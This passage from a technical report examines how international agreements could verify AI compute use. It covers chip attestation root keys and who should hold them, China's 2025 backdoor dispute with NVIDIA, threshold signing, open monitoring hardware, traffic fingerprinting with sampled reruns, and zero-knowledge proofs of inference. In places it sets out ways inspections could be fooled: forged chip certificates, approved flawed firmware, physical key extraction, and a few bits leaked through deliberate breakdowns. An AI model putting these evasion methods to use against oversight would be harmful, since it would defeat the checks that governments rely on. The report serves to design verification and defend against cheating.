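The thief could, however, certify false chips from then on. A false chip would present a valid certificate chain, and the hospital's key service would release the keys to the scans because it does so once attestation succeeds. The thief would also need to direct the hospital's work to the false machine, which would probably require the operator's help. NVIDIA alone could therefore do little with this power at a distant site. It would be much more useful to a government with authority over both NVIDIA and the operator.

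A false certificate could also mislead an inspector by supporting a false report that the ministry's chips had only translated documents. In this case, the operator may well want to help with the deception.

The root holder could also approve bad firmware. NVIDIA signs the firmware that its chips will start and publishes the list of valid fingerprints. If a listed version had a hidden flaw, a chip running it would report the correct fingerprint and pass. Outsiders can examine only some of the code. Gu and colleagues used about 4.2 million reads to scan the range of addresses through which a host computer controls an H100. They found that 1,042 fields still returned values in confidential mode. They could not establish what these fields are for, and they asked NVIDIA to be more open about them.

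The key holder can block customers by revoking a chip's certificate. Unlike remote shutdown, revocation leaves the chip able to calculate, but the chip then fails the check, so a careful customer will not send it anything confidential. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate for a whole model, every chip of that model would fail the check at once.

Finally, the holder may see who is checking which chips. Each check sends queries to NVIDIA's revocation service, and each chip has a unique identity certificate, so the service could learn which chip somebody checked, when, and from which network address. If 14,000 chips at the invented site were checked within a few minutes, that would probably mean the AI developer was starting or restarting a large job.

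### China's dispute with NVIDIA

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company sold in China. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips and that, according to American AI experts, NVIDIA's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown (TRT World, 2025). It demanded that NVIDIA explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents (Fortune, 2025).

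The part about lawmakers was true. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to determine where exported chips are. Congressman Bill Foster, a former chip designer, told Reuters that year that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an NVIDIA blog post from August 2025, denies that the company's chips contain any of these and compares proposals for such controls with the Clipper Chip, a 1993 project of the US National Security Agency. That chip encrypted messages while the government kept access to the keys, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The comparison does not quite fit attestation, because NVIDIA's attestation keys, unlike the Clipper keys, cannot decrypt anything. But the post also objects to any single point of failure, and that objection applies to a root key that one company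 controls.

The denial may be accurate, but China has no good way to confirm it while so much of the design is secret. In September 2025 the same regulator told Alibaba and other companies to cancel orders for another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The order was not public, so any connection with the backdoor complaint is a guess.

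That December, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that NVIDIA had built software that could estimate a chip's location using the chip's confidential computing features and the time that messages took to reach NVIDIA's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. According to Free Malaysia Today's article of the same title (2025), Blackwell chips would get it first because of their stronger attestation features, and NVIDIA said that its servers could only read the data and could not disable a chip.

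Within a year, at the end of November 2026, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to use the software, which had been optional. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, can locate chips for US government audits. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed.

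The act would help authorities find chips but not disable them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before it connects. He says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could meet the act's requirements, which the industry's trade association had called potentially unworkable. NVIDIA has not confirmed his account.

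China did admit some NVIDIA chips in the meantime. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Eastland writes that NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s in China by November.

This gives China a reason to reject an inspection scheme that relies on NVIDIA's root key, since the US government can pressure NVIDIA, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* warns that foreign governments more generally may come to distrust chips with mandatory tracking. The United States would have the same objection to a Chinese root key. According to James, domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market, so an agreement between the two countries would have to cover chips from both.

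### When the suspect owns the building

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical access to a server can obtain attestation keys, including keys that undermine NVIDIA's attestation (TEE.fail, reported by SecurityWeek). Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this kind remain outside the intended scope of its protection.

That position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers. The hospital mostly worries about a curious administrator or a hacker, and the operator has locks, guards and a reputation to protect. In an inspection, the party under suspicion may have physical access to the server. A valid signature from inside its building is then weak evidence unless the inspector knows that nobody has tampered with the server.

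The inspector would need seals, tamper-evident housings or a permanent presence on site no matter who held the root key. Even a trustworthy key holder can vouch only for the chips as they left the factory, because it cannot watch what happens to them later.

### Possible holders

| Holder of the root | Could forge | Could block | Could observe | Who would refuse to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
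| Chip maker | Certificates for false chips, approval of bad firmware | Confidential work on any chip it made | Which chips people check, and when | Rivals of its home government |
| Operator | Reports about its own site | Its own tenants | Little that it doesn't already know | Inspectors, and customers who want protection from the operator |
| One government | Everything the maker could | Tenants at home and abroad | Checks at foreign sites | Other governments |
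| International body | Everything the maker could | Tenants in every member state | Checks in every member state | States that doubt its staff or its security |
| Several parties together | Only what enough of them agree to forge | New approvals, if enough of them refuse | Depends on who runs the online services | Any party that the others can outvote |

The operator is the worst choice to hold the attestation keys, because confidential computing exists largely to protect customers from the operator. A spy inside an international body could do as much damage as one inside NVIDIA, and more governments would have reason to plant one there, despite the body's apparent neutrality.

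The power to observe is the easiest to remove. The root holder could publish one signed list of all revoked chips every day instead of answering queries about single chips. Everyone would download the whole list, so the holder would no longer learn which chip anyone was checking. However, customers could go on trusting a revoked chip for up to a day.

### Any three of five

The last row of the table depends on joint signing, also called threshold signing. The parties split one private key into shares, and a set number of shares can produce a signature without anyone assembling the whole key. The finished signature looks like any other, so the hospital's software could verify it the same way however many parties took part.

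Suppose five parties each hold one share of the signing key: the United States, China, NVIDIA, an international agency and a neutral country that both rivals accept. Any three can sign. NVIDIA finds a flaw in its firmware and writes a fix, whose fingerprint must be added to the list of valid versions. The agency and the neutral country examine the fix and sign along with NVIDIA. Every checker then accepts it, even though neither the United States nor China has signed.

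If *m* of *n* parties must sign an attestation, any *m* of them can forge one together, and any *n* − *m* + 1 can block one by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so each increase of one in the number of parties needed to forge reduces the number needed to block by one.

| Signatures needed out of five | Parties needed to forge | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
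| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Joint signing also makes theft harder. If each holder had a 5 percent chance of having its share stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of three of the five shares being stolen in the same year would be about 0.1 percent. A capable intelligence agency would presumably target all five holders at once, so the true figure would be higher.

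A larger problem is that the five parties are not equally independent. Of the ten possible groups of three signers, four leave out China and four leave out the United States. But American law might be able to compel NVIDIA to sign, in which case the United States would need only one more signature, so China would be unwise to accept these terms.

The agreement could instead require approval from both rivals and any one of the other parties. Neither rival could then approve anything without the other's knowledge, but either could delay an urgent repair indefinitely. Revocation is harder still, because a government that had broken the agreement could veto the revocation of its own chips. The agreement would probably need a low approval threshold for repairs and a high one for any change that lets a monitor send out more information. A party under suspicion might lose its vote on its own chips.

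The cryptography is mature, and companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers already use it. The main expenses would be five secure sites and enough skilled staff for each party to examine what it signs, since a party that signs without checking adds no protection.

### An agreed root for existing chips

Five parties can share a root key only if the chips' certificates lead to it, and today they lead to NVIDIA's. Changing this may not require new chips. Each chip already has its own identity key, so the parties could read the public half from every chip an operator declares and issue their own certificate for it. The checking software relies on a local copy of the root certificate, so someone could change it to use a different root.

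The parties would then run their own revocation list and list of valid firmware. NVIDIA could no longer revoke the ministry's chips for this purpose, or add a false chip after the parties had finished registering the real ones.

NVIDIA's chips would still start only firmware that NVIDIA had signed, so the parties could reject a version but not replace it with their own. They would also have to trust that nobody had kept a copy of the secrets in the fuses. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of features built into AI chips, and add that insecure chips may need replacing.

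Issuing certificates for the 20,000 chips at the invented site would be cheap compared with the chips themselves. Reviewing every firmware release would cost much more, and NVIDIA would have to show its source code to experts from rival countries, which it may refuse to do. The components of such a scheme exist, but the parties would still have to combine them into a working system and test it.

### Open hardware that rivals can examine

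A more thorough solution is to use hardware whose design is not secret. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical report for the British research agency ARIA, develops the flexHEG device mentioned earlier. An open-source "guarantee processor" would check an AI chip's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The processor would accept an update only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance had approved it, so joint signing would be built into the device. Different kinds of updates could require different stakeholders, and an update could change the rules for later ones.

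In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits in the path of data entering and leaving the AI chip. The inspector then doesn't have to trust what happens inside NVIDIA's chip, because the evidence comes from the open device next to it.

Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it. Rivals could take apart a random sample of devices and compare them with the design. If someone had altered 1 percent of the 20,000 devices at the invented site, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered device. The examiners would still have to recognize the alteration, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its published design as an unsolved research problem.

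Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to install such a device.

- The manufacturer could build it into new chips, which gives the best security. They estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the total of 3.7 to 7.9 years would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034.
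- Others could fit it to existing chips, for example by replacing the card that connects a chip to the network. This is faster and needs less help from NVIDIA, but the device is easier to separate from the chip it is meant to watch.
- NVIDIA could add some of the functions to its own firmware. That would be faster again, but auditors would be back to examining code on a proprietary chip.

A retrofit may also conflict with the hospital's privacy. NVIDIA's confidential mode currently prevents outside devices from reading the chip's memory, so NVIDIA would have to change the mode if a guarantee processor needed that access. The hospital would then have to trust the guarantee processor as well as the NVIDIA chip.

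The report does not estimate a price, but it gives a rough guess that data center owners would tolerate an extra cost of 1 or 2 percent ordinarily, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with strong support from the top. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Only a retrofit could now come close to that date, and rivals would still need time to examine it.

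### Designs without a jointly trusted processor

The two sides could also avoid sharing a processor. The low-trust system described earlier takes this approach, and Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides guard.

At the hypothetical site, the inspector and the operator could each bring a computer they trust to a locked room. Both machines repeat the same piece of the AI developer's work, perhaps using a recording of its network traffic, and compare the result with the developer's declaration. If the machines' results differ, the two sides investigate. To pass off a false result, someone would have to corrupt both machines, which come from rival suppliers, in the same way.

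The developer's code and data would also be inside the inspector's computer, so their secrecy has to come from the physical security of the room, not from a certificate. The operator controls every cable that leaves the room, allows out only a short answer, and keeps or destroys the machines afterwards.

This arrangement is probably the most expensive to run. It needs separate computer clusters, guards from both sides and tamper-proof enclosures, and Baker and colleagues list the clusters and enclosures among the things that still need to be developed. Even without cheating, results can differ slightly between machines because different chips round numbers differently, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how much difference to allow.

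The locked room would let two governments check a training run without agreeing on a root key, but it would not protect the hospital from the operator. The hospital would still use confidential mode for that, which relies on NVIDIA's root key. It can accept that key without China having to accept it too, because the evidence that governments exchange and the encryption that protects a tenant don't have to depend on the same keys.

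## Recording and rerunning samples of the work

Two guarded computers in a locked room can repeat a piece of the AI developer's work, but the inspector must first know that the site's chips did that piece. An operator who could choose afterwards which piece to rerun would choose something harmless. The inspector therefore needs a record of the work that nobody can change later, and customers would prefer not to provide one.

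A commitment meets both needs. It is a short fingerprint of the data, like the ones that can link jobs into runs, and the inspector receives it while the work is going on. The data stays on site. The check then has three steps:

1. A device fingerprints the work as it happens and sends the inspector only the fingerprints.
2. Days or months later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the originals.
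3. In a sealed facility, computers confirm that the originals match the fingerprints, run the work again and report whether the results agree.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

Shavit worked out this sequence for training in 2023. In his design, a chip's firmware pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in his examples, and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. A fingerprint of the copy stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspector trusts. A large model occupies many chips, so each copy contains only a slice of it.

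The operator also keeps a "training transcript" of the settings, the training data in the order the chips used it, and complete sets of weights saved at intervals. The inspector gets fingerprints of these as well. Later, the inspector visits some randomly chosen chips, reads the fingerprints stored there, and asks for the transcript that explains each one.

A large run leaves traces on thousands of chips, so inspectors are likely to find one by examining only a few. Suppose someone at the invented site reached the cap of 10²⁵ operations, then did another 10²⁵ within a month. The second half alone would need about 3,900 chips, or 19 percent of the site. By Shavit's formula, an inspector who examined 12 chips that month would have about a 90 percent chance of finding a snapshot from it. He estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of this size among ten million chips worldwide, fewer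 than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

To check a transcript, the inspector reruns only a few segments of the training run. For each segment, computers in a "trusted cluster", which has no outside connections, load a saved set of weights, train on the recorded data for a number of steps, and compare the result with the next saved set.

But the scheme burdens small customers. A slice of weights doesn't show how large the run was, so the operator needs a transcript for every training run on a chosen chip, even a student's experiment. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way to tell training from work such as climate modeling, so he would have exempted some chips. He did not settle how to ensure that a transcript is the original. The snapshots also depend on the chip's firmware, and therefore on the chip maker.

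### Recording the traffic instead

Newer designs avoid relying on the chip maker by recording what passes through the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes routing every connection between a data center and the outside world through a recording device. The device fingerprints the contents of small groups of packets (the pieces in which networks send data) and passes only the fingerprints to the inspector.

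The operator has to be sure that the device sends nothing else. A splitter, little more than two glass fibers fused together, therefore gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator calculates the same fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the ones the device sent. Cankaya's earlier research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, argued for keeping such devices simple enough to inspect physically and moving the complicated checks elsewhere.

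A fingerprint cannot be reversed, but an inspector might guess a very short record. If one fingerprint covered a single word of a chatbot's answer, the inspector could fingerprint all of the roughly 200,000 words in the model's vocabulary until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could guess meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or fingerprinting about 100 packets together. The ministry should insist on groups of about 100 packets, because its program attaches short labels to documents and may have only a few dozen labels to choose from.

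*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, takes a similar approach but fingerprints the traffic in encrypted form. When the inspector picks an output, the operator must show that a permitted program, given the recorded inputs, would probably have produced it. If a rerun gives a recorded word the probability *p*, the unexplained information in that word is usually measured as −log₂ *p* bits. That is zero if the rerun was certain to produce the word and one bit if the probability was one half. The fewer unexplained bits a site's outputs contain, the less room they have for the results of undeclared work.

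### How many samples an inspector needs

If a share *f* of the records is false, a single random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* checks find at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The formula does not include the total number of records. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, gives the chances in the middle columns below. The last column applies the same numbers of checks to the chatbot service that gives a billion answers a day.

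| Checks | Chance of finding a false share of 1% | Chance of finding a false share of 0.1% | Part of a day's answers opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1 in 10 million |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1 in a million |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 3 in a million |

These figures assume that a rerun always recognizes a false record. For them to apply to a compute cap, each record should also stand for about the same amount of chip-time. In the earlier example, the developer's legal run would reach the cap with extra work equal to about 2 percent of the site's monthly chip-time. If all of that work took place in one month, 300 checks would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding some of it.

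Sampling therefore intrudes little on large services, but how much it intrudes on a small customer depends on how the inspector draws the sample. The next table divides 300 monthly checks among the tenants of the invented site in proportion to how many chips each one uses.

| Who has the chips | Checks a month | What a check brings into the facility |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 0.9 | The tumor detector and one or more scans |
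| University | 13.5 | The simulation program and its inputs |
| Nobody (reported idle) | 30.6 | Nothing, if the chips were idle |
| Ministry | 45 | The translation model and some documents |
| AI developer | 210 | The model, with training data or a user's request |

The hospital would face about 11 checks a year. If the inspector instead wanted 300 checks a month from each tenant, the hospital would face 3,600 a year, which is hard to justify for a customer with only 60 chips.

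Sampling protects a model much less than it protects users' requests. The developer can limit how many requests are opened, but each rerun needs the complete weights, so the developer's most valuable file enters the facility with the first check.

The amount of text a check opens depends on the size of each recorded group. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which one fingerprint covers 150 packets of one token each. The first 120 packets belong to one user's answer and the other 30 to the start of another user's, so a single challenge opens both conversations. At this size, 300 challenges would open 45,000 tokens of answers, about the length of a short novel, along with the requests behind them. If each fingerprint instead covered one second of traffic on a cluster of 100,000 chips running at full speed, 300 challenges would open 60 billion tokens. Smaller groups are therefore better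 for users, as long as nobody can guess their contents.

Training has a similar trade-off, but against storage. The developer's legal run uses 5,000 chips for about 1,250 hours, and its 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each.

| Weights saved every | Storage for the whole run | Computation for 300 reruns, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 250 terabytes | 24% |
| Ten minutes | 1,500 terabytes | 4% |
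| Minute | 15,000 terabytes | 0.4% |

The storage figures are somewhat low, because repeating a training step exactly also requires some of the training software's bookkeeping data. But disks are cheap compared with AI chips, so frequent saving still looks like better value, though the developer would then have to guard 75,000 copies of its unfinished model.

### Inside the sealed facility

Cankaya's draft describes the facility in the most detail. The facility contains at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The clusters come from different suppliers and connect to the outside only through a few guarded fibers. All three receive the same originals, check them against the fingerprints, rerun the work and compare their verdicts. Nothing leaves the facility until the verdicts match.

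Within each cluster, a small and simple computer supervises the powerful chips that do the rerun. Those chips receive the inputs but not the recorded result, so they can produce a matching answer only by doing the calculation. If everything matches, the facility by default reports only the fingerprints it checked. If something breaks the rules, the facility can report the fingerprint of the suspicious record without showing the contents.

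| Stage | Operator | Inspector | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A copy of the traffic, readable unless the customer encrypts it | Nothing | Its own work |
| Commitment | The fingerprints | The same fingerprints, and when they arrive | Nothing new |
| Labeling, if the operator agrees to it | The labels it writes | Labels such as "file download" | Nothing new |
| Challenge | Which fingerprints the inspector picked | The same | Nothing, unless the operator passes it on |
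| Rerun | The originals it loads | Nothing, although a machine it supplied holds the originals | Nothing |
| Result | The agreed answer | The same answer | Nothing, unless the operator passes it on |

The number of fingerprints also tells the inspector how much traffic there was, even without labels.

The inspector's machine handles readable weights and customer data, so the operator has to make sure the machine cannot communicate with its owner. The draft warns that a leak of just a few bits could matter. Even a deliberate breakdown can carry a bit of information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many breakdowns to tolerate before they investigate.

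The conference paper on unexplained information offers three ways to arrange the rerun, which differ in whose machine reads the customer's data:

- The operator reruns the work on its own machine, inside an enclosure that the inspector controls. The inspector's hardware need not touch readable data.
- The inspector reruns the work on its own machine, inside an enclosure that the operator controls. Secrecy then depends on the operator's enclosure.
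- The operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and no one else reruns the work.

The AI developer would presumably prefer to keep its weights on the operator's machine, especially if the developer is also the operator. The hospital has less reason to keep its scans there, since it doesn't want the operator to see them.

Whichever machine does the rerun, customers also depend on the people who build and guard the facility. Cankaya writes that no accepted method can prove a complex chip free of hidden flaws, so his design doesn't require a chip that all sides trust. Inspectors could work in teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. He has not settled how each side would install its machines or how to supply them with power securely. None of the three clusters belongs to the hospital, so it has to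 rely on the operator to guard a tumor scan as carefully as the developer would guard its weights.

### Keeping the originals

A fingerprint is useful only while somebody has the original. Under Cankaya's design, an operator that cannot produce a matching original fails the challenge, so it has to keep every original for as long as the inspector may ask for it.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed to record a year of output from a cluster of 100,000 chips that answers users' requests at full capacity. At 200 bytes of traffic per token, the archive would fill about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). The disks would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. They consider this estimate an upper limit, because compression and more efficient packaging could shrink the archive by several orders of magnitude.

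The archive would exist only because of the inspection, and it would reveal far more than the few records the inspector opens. A thief who reached the archive would not need to attack the sealed facility. Baker and colleagues recognize that storing users' data to verify inference raises confidentiality concerns, though they see several ways to reduce them.

A short retention period is the most obvious protection for customers. Cankaya, however, wants inspectors to be able to return to old records with better software. That is a good way to deter cheating, but it means customers can't know when they hand over their data what kind of program will eventually read it. Deletion can also cause false alarms. If a hospital erases a scan at a patient's request, the missing record will look like a violation if inspectors later challenge it. The agreement would need a fixed period for challenges and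 an accepted way to record lawful deletions.

Encryption could keep the operator from reading the archive. Cankaya and colleagues allow traffic to be fingerprinted in encrypted form, with the operator storing the keys. The hospital could presumably store its own keys instead and release one only for a challenge. The hospital would then become a record keeper for an arms control agreement, and losing a key would have the same consequences as losing the scan.

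### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI chips add long lists of numbers and may change the order when they process a different number of requests together. The differences are tiny, but in a chatbot they occasionally change a word, and every later word depends on it.

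For training, Shavit would accept recomputed weights that were close enough to the recorded ones. A wider tolerance produces fewer false alarms but weakens the check. If an honest rerun failed once in a thousand times, then by the sampling formula, 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. After a false alarm, the inspector would want to see more of an innocent customer's work.

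Exact repetition would remove most of this problem. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows that software can predict and reproduce a chip's rounding decisions, so that the result matches to the last digit. According to the draft by Cankaya, who works at MIRI, the operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last item changes while a service is running, and because it is a single number, the facility does not need the text of everyone else's requests from the same moment.

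The demonstration used a fairly small model, with 4 billion weights, and software not built for speed. Developers could also make their systems repeatable from the start. Cankaya and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in 2026 released software that gives the same results no matter how the chips group requests, supposedly with little loss of performance.

A mismatch can still come from faulty equipment or a mistake in the operator's records. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or intent. These steps matter to customers as much as the routine checks do, because most of the disclosure could happen during them.

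### Where to put the facility, and when it could be ready

Cankaya would build a facility inside each monitored data center, so that customers' data never leaves, even in encrypted form. This would require many facilities, and data could leak from any of them. *Verification for International AI Governance* would pair its purpose-built devices with a "mutually verified data center", which both sides have checked and which runs computations without revealing the data. It considers placing this center on neutral ground. One shared center would be easier to guard than dozens of small ones, but the originals would have to be sent there, and the ministry may refuse to send its documents abroad, however they are encrypted.

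Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. He also wants operators to be able to install it within weeks or months. Nobody has shown that this is possible. He and his colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet tested their design in hardware. The conference paper on unexplained information only sketches a plan for a prototype.

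Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* is a laboratory notebook that explores how to build a traffic-fingerprinting device. The company would combine the device with reruns and with memory wipes, which fill a machine's memory with random data to show that it holds nothing else. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes and wiping their disks would take several hours. Customers could not use the chips or disks during the wipes. According to *Fides*, an open-source software model of such a recorder, Amodo Design has graded the 17 strands of engineering that this approach requires and found four active, six not started and seven not on track. If that second-hand count is right, how soon the approach is ready depends more on hiring engineers than on new science.

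Methods for recording training will probably take longer to develop than methods for recording inference. A chatbot's requests and answers are small enough to record at the edge of a group of a few hundred chips. A training run can occupy thousands of chips, which exchange far more data among themselves than they send outside. The recorder must either cover all connections into and out of the cluster or sample its fastest internal links, and Amodo Design is still investigating whether those links would work after a splitter diverts some of their light. The AI developer's training run, which is the main target of a compute cap, is therefore the hardest work at the site to record. Cankaya treats the sealed facility as the plan for now and would replace it with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

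## Cryptographic proofs that a rule was kept

With a zero-knowledge proof, the AI developer would send the inspector a file proving that a statement about its work is true, and the inspector would check the file on an ordinary computer. The code and weights would stay on the developer's machines. Nobody would have to rerun the work in a sealed facility, and neither side would have to trust a chip maker's key.

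### Proving something without showing it

Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is color-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the colors differ, she is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers, Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. He already knew whether he had swapped them, so Ana's answers told him only that she could see a difference.

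With a zero-knowledge proof, an honest prover can convince the checker, a false claim almost never passes, and the checker learns only that the claim is true. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call these properties completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. They also want succinctness, meaning that checking the proof takes much less work than the original computation.

Ana needs Ben there to toss the coin. To put a proof in a file that anyone can check later, the prover instead calculates the coin tosses from a fingerprint of the data it has already committed to, so it cannot choose them freely.

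Proofs about AI models use random tests in a similar way. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that table C is the product of tables A and B, an inspector could pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

If each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion, and an error in C would almost certainly make the equation false. Zero-knowledge systems apply related tests to tables that the inspector never sees. The prover sends commitments to the tables and masks the few values it has to reveal.

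For a finished model, the procedure has three steps:

1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. The model answers a question.
3. The developer produces a proof that these weights give this answer to this question, and the inspector checks it against the commitment.

### FlashProve

Anthropic published a system of this kind, FlashProve, in early November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the prototype with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

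| Task | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per 16 million or so requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Storing or sending a proof | About 19 megabytes for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

Producing FlashProve's proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model with ordinary software, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that the comparison is with processing prompts, so the ratio for a whole chatbot service may differ. FlashProve uses about nine seconds of chip time to prove 1,000 tokens. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove that many tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite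 comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

If the ratio of 72 held for the chatbot service that occupies nearly 6,000 chips, proving every answer would take more than 400,000 chips. But an inspector can ask for proofs of only a random sample, picked after the developer has committed to all the answers, as with reruns. At FlashProve's measured speed, one H100 could prove 3,000 answers of about 1,000 tokens each in under eight hours. If 0.1 percent of all answers were false, a sample of that size would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Proofs for the developer's 100-billion-weight model would take longer, but the large amount of computation per answer matters much less when the sample is small.

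Proofs protect the developer better than reruns do, because its weights never enter a sealed facility, but they give users less protection. An inspector needs the question and the answer to check a FlashProve proof, so checking a sample of 3,000 proofs would expose 3,000 conversations. A different proof could identify a conversation by its fingerprint and keep the text secret, with some extra computation. Anthropic had little reason to build that, since its main example is a customer who checks the answer to their own question.

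Some methods need much less computation because they reveal part of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check that commits to a run in about 6 milliseconds. The older zero-knowledge system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion weights. But each spot check reveals some of the weights and intermediate results, and its security depends on weaker assumptions.

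The inspector must also trust the checking software. FlashProve comes with a slow checker written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and the team proved that this checker accepts only statements that its security theorem covers. The fast checker has agreed with the slow one on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Each government could write its own checker from the published protocol, which should be far easier than examining the other side's chips.

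### Whole numbers and rounded numbers

FlashProve's proofs do not cover exactly what an ordinary service runs. They require exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas AI chips constantly round their results. The test therefore used a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always chooses the highest-scoring token. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored answers from ordinary software matched this version's choices at every token. An inspector who insisted on exact matches would presumably have rejected all 192, even if the developer had used the right model.

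The developer could serve the whole-number version to the public, but that would mean changing its product to suit the inspection. FlashProve also has a looser check that accepts some departures from the model's first choice, but passing it does not establish how the service produced the text.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove the ordinary calculation instead. The service runs as usual and records intermediate results. The prover later takes random pieces of the calculation and shows that each is correct to within the rounding error that an honest chip could produce. In tests on five models, none of about 1.85 million honestly computed pieces of the main arithmetic failed the check.

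With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for an answer and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much computation for each proof. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights already took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that this version reveals no secrets is unfinished. These results come from a preprint by one independent researcher, so they need outside confirmation.

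Song also identifies a leak in proof systems that sometimes fail on honest work. Rounding can prevent a proof, and whether it does can depend on the hidden calculation, so a missing proof reveals a little about that calculation. Someone who can send many questions could collect this information. In an inspection, a missing proof would also look like a violation.

### Proving a training run

A compute cap applies mainly to training, which is harder to prove than inference because the proof has to cover the backward pass and the weight update as well as the forward pass, at every training step. Liang and colleagues compare the published systems, including Kaizen and ZKAudit, which prove training steps for small image-recognition models. The largest model for which anyone has proved a complete update step appears to have 13 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that result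 in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* for VeriLoRA, a system that proves a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

| System | Weights in the model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million | One training step | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | One training step | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | About 250 seconds |
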